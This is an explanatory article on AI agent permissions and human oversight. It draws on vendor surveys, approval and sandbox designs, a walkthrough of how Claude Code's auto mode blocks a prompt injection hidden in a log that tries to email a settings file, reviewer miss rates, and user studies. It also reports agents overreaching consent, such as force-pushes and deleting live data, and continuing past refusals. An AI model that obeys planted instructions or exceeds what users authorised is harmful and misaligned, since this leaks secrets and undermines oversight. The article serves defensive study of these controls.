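Managers have less reason to correct excessive access if they believe it isn't there. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches. Like three of the other surveys, it found a wide gap between a reassuring answer and a more specific one:

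| Sponsor | Respondents | Reassuring answer | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 | 84% have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Aembit | 228 | 57% are at least moderately confident that agents' access is well scoped | 74% say agents often get more access than they need |
| Cequence | 202 | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no excess access | 32.7% give agents only the access their task requires |
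| Token Security | 418 | 68% are highly confident in their visibility into agents | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year |

The two answers in each row don't always conflict. A company could know which databases its agents use without recording every action, so both answers from Illumio's respondents may be accurate. Discovering an unknown agent may even be a sign of good visibility, because a company has to look for unknown agents to find them.

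The Aembit answers are harder to reconcile. At least 31% of respondents must have given both answers, since 57% and 74% add up to 131%. Some may have been thinking of their own organisation when they expressed confidence and of agents in general when they said agents had too much access. Respondents with "moderate" confidence could also still have doubts.

Cequence's figures are the clearest sign of misplaced confidence. The 94% includes 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident". Even among the 48.5% who were "very confident", about a third or more must have worked at organisations that didn't limit agents to what their tasks required. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks such people are actually confident only that staff followed a procedure. For example, an engineer may have signed a policy promising to limit the agent's access, and the manager takes the signature as proof that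 the limit exists.

Survey results also depend heavily on how demanding the question is. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders surveyed by the data security company Rubrik claimed *full* visibility into their agents. This is far below Illumio's 84%, although the managers in the two surveys may have had similar knowledge.

### Why the limits seldom come later

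Illumio asked people to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, while built-in guardrails, containment and human oversight all ranked near the top. Many of the people who didn't choose it may still define permissions, since they could name only two controls. But 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

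Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, says organisations delay restricting a new agent because it is hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but he says "that day rarely comes".

The chain's engineer has good reasons to wait at first. They may not know whether the agent needs last year's prices or the currency table until it has handled some awkward imports. Limits that are too narrow make the import fail, and someone complains that morning, while limits that are too broad have no visible effect.

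Six months later, the engineer knows more about what access the agent needs but has less incentive to reduce it. The logs show what the agent has used so far, but not whether it will need other access for the year-end accounts. Other departments now depend on the agent. Whoever removes some of its access will be blamed if an import fails and will get little credit for preventing a breach. Each successful import also makes the existing access seem safer.

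Nandakumara's account is an executive's experience, and none of these surveys followed the same agents to see whether their access narrowed. In Cequence's survey, 38.1% gave agents broad standing access with periodic reviews, and only 7.9% reviewed such access rarely or never. Many organisations therefore revisit agents' access, at least on paper. A review that starts by asking whether anyone objects to the current access will probably leave it in place. If access expires unless someone renews it, the engineer has to justify keeping it.

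Cancelling a project may not end its access. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that organisations in the Cequence survey had discontinued or indefinitely paused about 30% of their pilots, and never cleaned up many of them. Only 21% of respondents in Token Security's survey had a formal process for retiring agents. Some of the projects that Aikido counts as stopped may therefore have left working passwords behind.

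Interviews with people who deploy agents are more encouraging. Pan and colleagues studied 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Of the systems with data on this, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One agent could investigate faults and write bug reports but couldn't change the live system. Others had to pass checks in a sandbox first.

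*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found similar caution in interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Every company that gave agents defined tasks of their own had people verify the results. One company in a safety-regulated field required two people to review code. Staff at four companies had experimented with more advanced uses of agents that they hadn't put into production.

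These teams limited their agents mostly to make them reliable. Pan and colleagues found that practitioners put quality and correctness ahead of security, and treated security as a by-product of the design. This suggests that teams add limits early when the limits also help the agent do its job, or when a regulator requires them. Removing access to customer records that the import never uses meets neither condition, so it is easy to postpone. Both studies may overstate how careful companies are, because they relied on organisations willing to discuss their agents with researchers.

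### Who answers for the agent

Someone is more likely to reduce an agent's access if they will have to answer for what it does. In many companies it isn't clear who that is. 1Password asked who was ultimately accountable in practice for agents' actions:

| Held accountable in practice | Share of 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|
| Team or department leadership | 24% |
| The person using the agent | 19% |
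| Company leadership | 17% |
| The security team | 13% |
| The agent itself | 5% |

When asked who *should* be accountable, 65% chose someone different from the person they had just named. Some of the variation in the table is harmless, since companies can reasonably assign accountability differently. The 65% is more worrying because it suggests that many employees don't accept the arrangement they work under.

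Responsibility for setting up agents' access is also spread across teams. In the Aembit survey, 28% said the security team led on agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Help Net Security reports that 28% would hold security or IT responsible for an agent's unintended action, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure.

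Meller and Nandakumara disagree about who should be responsible. Meller would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who typed the prompts. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the security chief responsible for the limits on what the agent can do and for how quickly someone can stop it.

Suppose the chain's agent emails customer records to a supplier. Under Meller's rule, the engineer who connected it to the records would answer for the leak. The rule gives the engineer a strong reason to refuse unnecessary access, but it is unfair if the sales director insisted on the access and the engineer had no power to say no. Nandakumara's division puts the director's reputation at stake too, but the director and the security chief could then argue about whether the leak resulted from a bad use of the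 agent or a bad limit on it.

Either rule would work better if the person responsible could also reduce the agent's access or stop the launch. Nandakumara warns that security becomes the default owner when a company names nobody else. The surveys only modestly support this, since 13% of 1Password's respondents named the security team and Aembit's 28% includes all of IT. Nandakumara also says that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect firms to name a person accountable for AI outcomes.

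### How sponsors shape the figures

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Aembit, for instance, paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey and analysed the answers. Even if respondents answered honestly, a sponsor can choose which problems to ask about and which answers to put in the headline.

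Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance found similar levels of confidence, but one was presented as evidence of overconfidence and the other as evidence of low confidence. In the survey for Aembit, 57% had moderate or high confidence in how their organisations scoped agents' access, and the press release contrasted this confidence with weak controls. The survey for the identity company Strata asked a different question, whether respondents were confident that their systems could manage agents' identities. In that survey, 18% were "highly confident" and another 35% were moderately confident, for a total of 53%. The Cloud Security Alliance described confidence as low because of the 18% figure.

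Matching headline figures can be just as misleading. The Token Security and Cequence surveys both reported 65%, but they measured different things. Token Security's figure is the share that had experienced an incident with agents, and according to the release, none reported zero business impact. Cequence's is the share that had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Only 29% of all Cequence respondents reported measurable harm, while about 36% had caught a near miss. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the agent security company Zenity commissioned, found security incidents at nearly half of organisations.

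Sponsors also tend to ask about failures that their products address. A company that sells access management has little reason to ask how often an agent lacked access it needed, or how much work a refused permission delayed. The figures are therefore mostly about excessive access, with almost nothing on how much restricting access hinders work, which a sales director with a Christmas deadline would want to know.

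## How security designs respond to human limits

An organization that makes someone responsible for an agent still has to decide what that person does while it runs. They might approve each command, approve a plan, set a boundary once, or leave most decisions to a model. The table applies five designs to the shop's price import.

| Design | What the operator sees | What the operator decides | What the operator can get wrong |
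|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | One action, such as a command that reruns the import | Whether it goes ahead | Approving it unread, or misjudging what it will do |
| Plan approval | The steps the agent proposes before it starts | Whether the approach is right | Assuming that the agent will keep to the plan |
| Sandboxing | Settings for folders, networks and accounts | How far the agent can reach | Setting the boundary too wide, or thinking it covers more than it does |
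| Automated review | Usually nothing, except when the model's blocks stop the work | How to word the task, and which systems count as trusted | Giving vague instructions, or no longer checking the results |
| Consequence-based approval | What the action would do, given what the agent has already done | Whether that outcome is acceptable | Trusting a summary that is wrong or incomplete |

Even a sandbox depends on continuing human judgement, because its boundaries tend to widen. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" adds to what an agent can do. As of April 2026, they found only two products that offered any way to narrow that access.

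### What agents offer and how they start

Wang and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism combines little effort for the user with strong protection. This is their own assessment, not a measurement. Their counts of research papers and products show which compromises companies have accepted:

| Mechanism | How it works | Papers | Products, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The operator limits folders, tools or networks | 4 | 16 |
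| Runtime approval | The operator allows or refuses actions during the work | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules, in ordinary language or in code | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Labels on data and tools limit where information can go | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A model checks each action against the user's prompt | 5 | 0 |

They conclude that academics concentrate on the two mechanisms that no company deploys. Their figures only partly support this, because policy specification, the mechanism with the most papers, appears in two-thirds of the products. Research and products differ more clearly in how the policies work. Researchers mostly propose formal rules that ordinary software enforces, while 5 of the 14 production examples rely on the model to obey written instructions, which a prompt injection can override. The count of zero deployments for intent anchoring was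 also doubtful even in April, since Anthropic had already described a reviewer that compares actions with the user's messages.

A product with several controls can still leave operators with only poor options. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they tried tended to either request approval frequently or rely on a reviewing model that users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permissions covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

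The 21 research designs reviewed were no better at combining strengths. Each aimed for at least one of three goals: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that always gives the same result in the same situation. None fully achieved all three.

An operator who changes nothing gets very different protection from different agents. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Six had no sandbox of their own. This selection shows the range:

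| Agent | Isolation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built-in sandbox | Rules allow, forbid or refer a command, and a model can review the referred ones |
| Gemini CLI | Built-in sandbox | The default mode asks before each tool call, and other modes range from read-only planning to approving everything |
| Claude Code | Sandbox that the operator has to turn on | Rules, then a model, then the operator |
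| OpenCode | None | Allows actions inside the project, but asks about other folders and files that usually hold passwords |
| Hermes | None of its own, but it can run inside containers or on remote machines | Blocks a short list of destructive commands even when the operator has turned other checks off |
| Pi | None | Runs tools without asking, unless the operator adds a check |

A developer who moves from Gemini CLI to OpenCode could easily be surprised by the different default settings. Gemini CLI would ask before deleting a file of prices in the project folder, whereas OpenCode would delete it without asking. To a developer who expects to be asked, the lack of a request suggests that nothing important has happened.

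Pi's documentation defends the lack of a sandbox on similar grounds, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The argument has some force, because operators do misread boundaries. But Pi's defaults leave operators unprotected unless they know to add isolation themselves.

### One action in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic calls automated review in Claude Code *auto mode*, and announced in October that it would extend the feature to most of its Claude apps. Its two accounts of the design describe how the checks handle an action. Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to repair the import and report the fault to the supplier, and the log contains a hidden instruction to attach the settings file.

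1. The agent reads the log. Reading can't change anything, so it goes ahead without review. A separate check scans the text for attempts to hijack the agent, and adds a warning if it finds one. Here it finds nothing.
2. The agent edits the import script. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. The agent proposes a Python command that emails the report with the settings file attached. The developer has a standing rule that allows every Python command, but auto mode sets such broad rules aside. A narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter, would still apply.
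4. A model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt. It flags the command, so a slower check reasons through the same information.
5. The reviewing model sees the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the log or the agent's own explanations. The hidden instruction therefore can't reach it through the log, and the agent can't talk it round. It can see that the developer requested a fault report and that the command would send out a file of passwords.
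6. Sending secrets to outsiders is a *hard denial*, a category the model is designed never to approve. The developer would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
7. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. It sends the report without the attachment.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if nobody is there to answer.

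When manual approval resumes, the operator has to make the hardest decisions, possibly after hours of not following the work. The operator might pay more attention to a rare request than to the fiftieth routine one, but would also know less about what led to it. Anthropic hasn't reported how well people judge these requests.

The two-stage check reduces false alarms but lets through more of the actions it is meant to stop. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick judgement alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

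In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. An operator can reduce such errors by saying what the agent must leave alone.

Outside tests since then have been encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for the reviewer than the headline results suggest. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode on invented examples of misbehaviour, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with every permission check off, the average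 success rate was only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

Better evidence for automated review comes from the same evaluation's tests of a competitor's product, Codex. Attacks on an OpenAI model in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own reviewer.

### Serious harm in real sessions

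Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions includes only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant deleting rows from a live database; and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

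Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

Users chose their own mode, which may have biased the comparison. If some kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval would look worse than it is. But people may also prefer auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, and that would make auto mode look worse than it is. The two percentages don't show which effect is larger.

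The comparison also depends on how many sessions were run and flagged in each mode, and Anthropic's post doesn't give those counts. As an invented example, suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The published rates would then mean about 6 harmful sessions in manual mode and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode would have slightly more harm overall despite its lower percentage.

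The grading may also favour auto mode. Auto mode's reviewer mostly fails by inferring consent that the user never gave, and the model that does the grading could make the same mistake when it scores how explicitly the user requested an action. The grading would then miss some of the harm that the reviewer let through.

Randomly assigning willing users to a mode and examining a sample of all their sessions would deal with the first two problems. People could grade some of the sessions to check for the third.

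### Whether operators' judgement is still needed

Anthropic defends automated review by arguing that it should be compared with how people actually behave. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, the model caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, however long the session lasted.

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable, for reasons that only partly depend on how good models are:

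- *Missing information*: only the user knows some of what decides whether an action is acceptable. No model can work out an unwritten agreement with a supplier from a prompt that doesn't mention it.
- *Shared weaknesses*: a model that guards another model can itself be open to manipulation.
- *Direct expression*: "only read files in this folder" is a rule that software can check exactly, whereas a model has to guess whether reading some other file serves the task.

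The strongest argument for having people approve an agent's actions is that the agent lacks information about what they intend, and the errors over consent support it. However, this argument shows only that people have to state their intentions at some point, not that they have to approve each command. A developer who writes "don't contact the supplier until I've seen the message" has supplied the missing information once. People also lack information when an approval request shows them only a line of code.

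Auto mode's design partly reduces the risk of shared weaknesses by keeping the text that might have misled the agent from the reviewer. But without that text, if the agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Wang and colleagues answer the objection that human approval can't keep up with agents by pointing to browser security warnings. Most people ignored the early warnings, and researchers improved matters by making them simpler and fewer rather than abolishing them. This precedent supports making approval requests fewer and clearer, and some form of automatic filtering is the obvious way to do that.

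A filter that people trust could make them supervise less, though. In Yan's experiment, people who saw requests that had already gone through automated review approved slightly more overreach than people who saw every action, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues found that some people took security warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. Neither study followed operators over weeks of using a filter, so the size of this effect is unknown.

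Any drop in later checking would have to be very large to cancel auto mode's benefit for a typical user. If auto mode led an operator to give up every later check, about 11 of 100 dangerous commands would get through at the rates in Anthropic's experiment. About 86 would get past the average tester, so later checks would have to catch roughly 75 of those to match auto mode, and they cannot undo the leak of a password. An expert who would have stopped 95 of the 100 by reading them would do better without auto mode, missing only 5.

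The dispute is therefore largely about whose attention the model replaces. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop's developer could leave routine repairs to auto mode and read every change to the live price table. This works only if those changes are few enough to read properly.

### Approval organised around consequences

Someone who reads every request carefully can still miss a danger that isn't visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the user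 can't tell from the request that the file contains the full invoices.

Their interface shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment contains rows from the full invoices. The user can open the recorded events that the statement is based on. The interface doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user still has to judge that.

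They compared it with three other interfaces. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface, made 12 decisions apiece, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
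| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, and the 95% interval, from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, includes no effect. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each interface.

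The value of such an interface depends on how often an operator sees it. If these rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, replacing the short description with the consequence view would stop about 3 more harmful actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five hours longer. That is a lot of work for ordinary requests, but it could be worthwhile for the few that software has already flagged as suspicious or unclear.

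The accuracy of the consequence statement depends on the software behind it. In a separate test without people, the monitor that tracks where data came from detected 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions itself, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. If the monitor misses a violation, the operator sees a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues say a further study should deliberately show people wrong summaries to find out whether they notice.

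A model can also judge consequences in the operator's place. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command once in an isolated container, after saving a copy of the container's state. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and which outside connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

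In tests where a harmless-looking command set off hidden damage, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the command was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. Caper has to keep the network off while it tries a command, because restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent email.

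### Where to place checkpoints

Operators can also review an agent's work at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. They typically looked at the result, searched the steps for the first mistake, explained the correction, and waited for the agent to redo everything from that point.

The researchers turned this into a calculation. For each possible next checkpoint, the expected time to finish is the sum of:

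- the time needed to check the work there
- the chance that everything is right so far, multiplied by the time needed for the remaining steps
- for each step where the first mistake might be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time needed to find it, correct it, redo the later steps and finish

A computer works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total.

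Suppose an agent takes 12 steps of 10 seconds each and makes its first mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only 3 steps, which saves 80 seconds. If the first mistake is at step 12, the early check saves no time, and the time spent on it is wasted.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the calculated checkpoints.

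These agents got each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time, so about two-thirds of runs would contain a mistake. If an agent got 99% of steps right, 89% of 12-step tasks would need no correction. Frequent checks would then mostly waste time, and might also lead people to stop looking for mistakes. Participants had good reason to stay alert, because six of the seven tasks each of them supervised contained a mistake.

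The calculation also depends on people recognising a mistake when they check, but in the earlier observations they missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 runs. And it measures only time, so a leaked password counts as a few steps to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The shop's developer might need no check while the agent tries out repairs on a copy of the data, but would want one before it changes live prices or writes to the supplier.

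### Tests with people and tests with models

Researchers have tested four designs with people: per-action approval, user-written rules, the consequence view and scheduled checkpoints. The only data on plan approval is Anthropic's rejection rate from ordinary use. The comparisons of sandboxes and default settings rely on source code, documents and the researchers' own trials, and did not observe operators choosing a boundary. In the tests of Caper, a model made every decision.

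Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, also tested their design without human participants. In their design, trusted software writes the approval message from the exact action, so the agent can't misdescribe what it is about to do. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks with these messages and 30% without them. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

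People would probably benefit much less than a model. In Hossain and colleagues' test, volunteers still approved 43.3% of unsafe actions when they could see the exact details. The two tests used different tasks, but a tired operator may not read the whole message every time, as a model does.

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that flooded a simulated person with requests got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. That figure depends on how careless the researchers made the simulated person, and they say it isn't evidence of how often real people would catch an attack.

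## How operators' attitudes and behaviour are studied

Researchers have to study real operators to learn how they behave, because designers decide how careless a simulated approver is. Interviews and surveys can reveal people's reasons, but someone who approves a dangerous command without noticing the danger can't report the mistake afterwards. Experiments and usage records can show such mistakes but seldom explain them.

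### Interviews

Salerno and colleagues used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a list of topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. They tested their questions on two people, then looked for interviewees who differed in role, experience, country and use of agents. Most interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

The next job is to turn transcripts into codes, which are short labels for what people said. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." That remark might pass through these steps (the wording of the codes is illustrative):

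1. A researcher picks out the excerpt because it bears on how people handle requests.
2. The researcher gives it a descriptive code that stays close to the words, such as "gets more requests than they can read".
3. The team merges codes that express the same idea, perhaps under "too many requests".
4. Related codes become a category. Here it is "triggers less scrutiny", which also includes familiarity with the agent's requests.

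Because two people can read the same excerpt differently, two of the researchers coded two transcripts together before dividing up most of the rest. A third independently recoded two transcripts so that they could discuss any differences. They also asked an outsider to trace some findings back to the transcripts. The outsider found some excerpts hard to interpret without the interviewer's question, which is a good reason to be wary of short quotations in any interview study.

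Salerno and colleagues stopped at 18 interviews because they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews produce no new codes. Few new codes appeared after the twelfth interview and none in the last two. This suggests they had heard most of the views common among people like their interviewees, but it doesn't show how common each view is.

A study can also reach saturation and still miss rare views. If 5% of practitioners held some view and would mention it in an interview, there would be about a 40% chance (0.95^18) that none of 18 randomly chosen people would mention it. These interviewees weren't a random sample. Nine worked in Sweden, 13 worked for companies with more than 500 staff, and only one worked at a start-up.

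Interviews are most useful for learning what an event meant to someone. A log could show that Codex carried on after several refusals, but not that the user felt it had worked around the refusals.

### Surveys

A survey can show how many people recognise a habit that came up in interviews. Salerno and colleagues based their survey's answer options on the interview codes, so the survey was much less likely to uncover anything new. They dropped a question about unexpected agent behaviour after a trial with three doctoral students because the ready-made answers felt too restrictive. Respondents gave only 21 free-text answers across seven questions.

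How researchers recruit respondents limits how widely their survey percentages apply. Salerno and colleagues recruited through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media, and asked interviewees to pass the survey on. More than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, presumably because many of the contacts worked there. Recruiting 1,000 people the same way would reduce random variation in the percentages but wouldn't make them more representative of practitioners in general.

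The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the survey's attention check, a question that tells people which answer to choose. This removes people who tick boxes at random, but someone can pass the check and still misjudge their own habits. In a study of how carefully people read, it may also remove some of the least careful readers. HAT-Lab, the experiment with compromised agents, has a similar problem because Li and colleagues excluded 26 of their 329 original participants, including nine who finished the 40-minute study in less than 20 minutes.

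A screening question can also exclude relevant users. Salerno and colleagues asked whether people had noticed agents requesting permission, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions. This reduced the sample from 115 to 107. Someone who runs an agent on full auto-approve might never see a request, so the survey's figures on permissions may leave out some of the people who rely on agents most.

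Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In this survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Reading requests carefully was one of several habits respondents could tick, and paying attention to permissions could include setting limits in advance. Even so, a writer could cite the higher figure as evidence that practitioners are careful, or the lower one as evidence that they are careless.

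### What a trust score leaves out

In HAT-Lab, 97.0% of participants were counted as trusting AI to complete tasks accurately. This figure comes from a single question with five options, and it includes everyone who chose the middle one. The question was about AI in general, so it didn't measure trust in the agent that participants were about to use, or in that agent's resistance to attack.

Researchers often use several questions to measure trust, so that one oddly worded item matters less. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge AI answers, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they could trust the AI tool, how confident they were in it and how reliable it was. A longer scale by Jian and colleagues, which *It makes you think* (2025) used unchanged, also includes items on whether the system is deceptive and whether the person is wary of it.

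Researchers who combine such answers into one score usually reverse the scores on the distrust items first. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust, but an operator could reasonably feel both. The shop's developer might think the import agent is very good at its job and also be wary of it, because a supplier's file could hijack the agent.

An overall score also doesn't show which tasks someone trusts the agent to do. The developer might give the agent 7 for reading logs and 1 for writing to suppliers, but 4 overall. A colleague who thinks it is mediocre at both would also give it 4 overall, yet the two should set very different permissions.

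A score also doesn't show whether the trust is deserved, which depends on how well the agent performs. Ma and colleagues labelled some Reddit posts as being about calibrated trust but drew no conclusions from them, because they couldn't tell from a post how reliable the agent was.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) criticises existing questionnaires for focusing on whether a system works and often ignoring its autonomy. It also says many scales lack rigorous validation, such as testing on a second sample or checking that the questions mean the same thing to different groups. Without the second check, developers and private users could score differently because they understood the word "reliable" differently.

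### Vignettes

A vignette is a short description of an imagined situation, followed by a question about what the person would do or want. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, participants read eight vignettes in random order and said whether the assistant should go ahead with the action in each one, ask first or never do it.

Vignettes let researchers change one detail at a time. For example, participants might read about an agent that asks to delete an old price table. Half could read that a backup exists and half that it doesn't. Within each group, half could read that the table is on a test machine and half that it is on the live server. Comparing the answers would show how much a backup matters in each place. It could take months for enough such requests to arise in ordinary work.

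People reading a vignette have time to think, and their answers have no consequences for them. Yan could compare the answers with behaviour because the same participants later decided about similar actions. Some approved what they had earlier ruled out. It isn't obvious which response better reflects what they wanted, since they may have thought more than usual about the vignette or less than usual about the later request.

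Answering the vignettes first may also have influenced the later decision. Someone who has just said "never" may refuse in order to be consistent. If so, the gap would have been wider without the vignettes. Everyone in the study answered them, so the data can't show whether this happened.

### Random assignment and fixed conditions

In a controlled experiment, researchers change something and measure what happens. If they assign people to conditions at random, each group should have similar proportions of cautious and careless people. A large difference in results is therefore probably due to the condition. Li and colleagues randomly assigned the three kinds of warning in HAT-Lab, but they could not randomly assign expertise or age. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about the effects of warnings than about the effects of expertise, despite the unexplained discrepancy in its group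 sizes.

Researchers also have to hold other conditions constant. Yan generated the reviewing model's decisions before the study began, so every participant with automated review received the same requests. Otherwise, some participants might have approved more overreach because they received more requests involving it. In HAT-Lab, the agents ran live. In earlier tests, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time with the chosen model. If that rate held, about 10 of the 909 tasks contained no successful attack for participants to notice.

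Another safeguard is preregistration, recording the planned measures, exclusions and analyses before collecting data. It stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only those with favourable results. Yan preregistered the comparison of how much overreach each system blocked. The finding that people with their own rules approved more of the requests they saw came from an exploratory analysis, so a new study needs to confirm it.

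### Hiding the purpose

Someone who knows that a study is about dangerous commands will look for them. Anthropic therefore didn't tell its testers what it was measuring, and Li and colleagues asked whether anything had seemed unusual but didn't mention an attack.

A study's purpose is hard to hide when participants do several tasks. HAT-Lab's sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task includes a question about whether anything seemed unusual. Two questions later, participants learn that one letter contained manipulated content and say how serious they think that is. Each participant did three tasks, so unless the researchers saved these disclosures for the end, participants knew about one manipulation before they said whether they had noticed the next. That would probably have led more of them to report something unusual, so even the low detection rate may be an overestimate.

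Hiding a study's purpose also means participants can't fully consent in advance. An ethics board approved HAT-Lab, and Li and colleagues explained the attacks to all participants afterwards.

### Realism and harmless danger

Researchers need a danger that looks real but can't hurt anyone. Anthropic changed only the text of an approval request, so the tester makes the same click as in ordinary work. HAT-Lab instead let its attacks succeed inside isolated workspaces, with a working imitation of webmail, PDF CVs and a complete set of program files.

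All of HAT-Lab's participants rated its tasks at least moderately realistic. The ratings are some evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but weaker evidence of how people would behave with their own email, because nobody loses a job, a customer or a database if a study task goes wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether users catch them. Doing this during people's everyday work would make the stakes feel real, but the software would have to prevent any planted action from running.

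Assessing one operator would take many planted errors. If the operator catches about 14% of them, researchers need roughly 45 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points either way. At one planted error per 100 requests, that means 4,500 requests. Planting errors more often would produce the estimate sooner, but the operator would also learn to expect them.

### What a 95% interval covers

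The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. A different group of testers would have produced a slightly different number, and a 95% interval expresses that uncertainty:

- The detection rate is 143 ÷ 1,053 = 0.136.
- Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) = 0.0106.
- The interval is 0.136 ± 1.96 × 0.0106, or about 11.5% to 15.6%.

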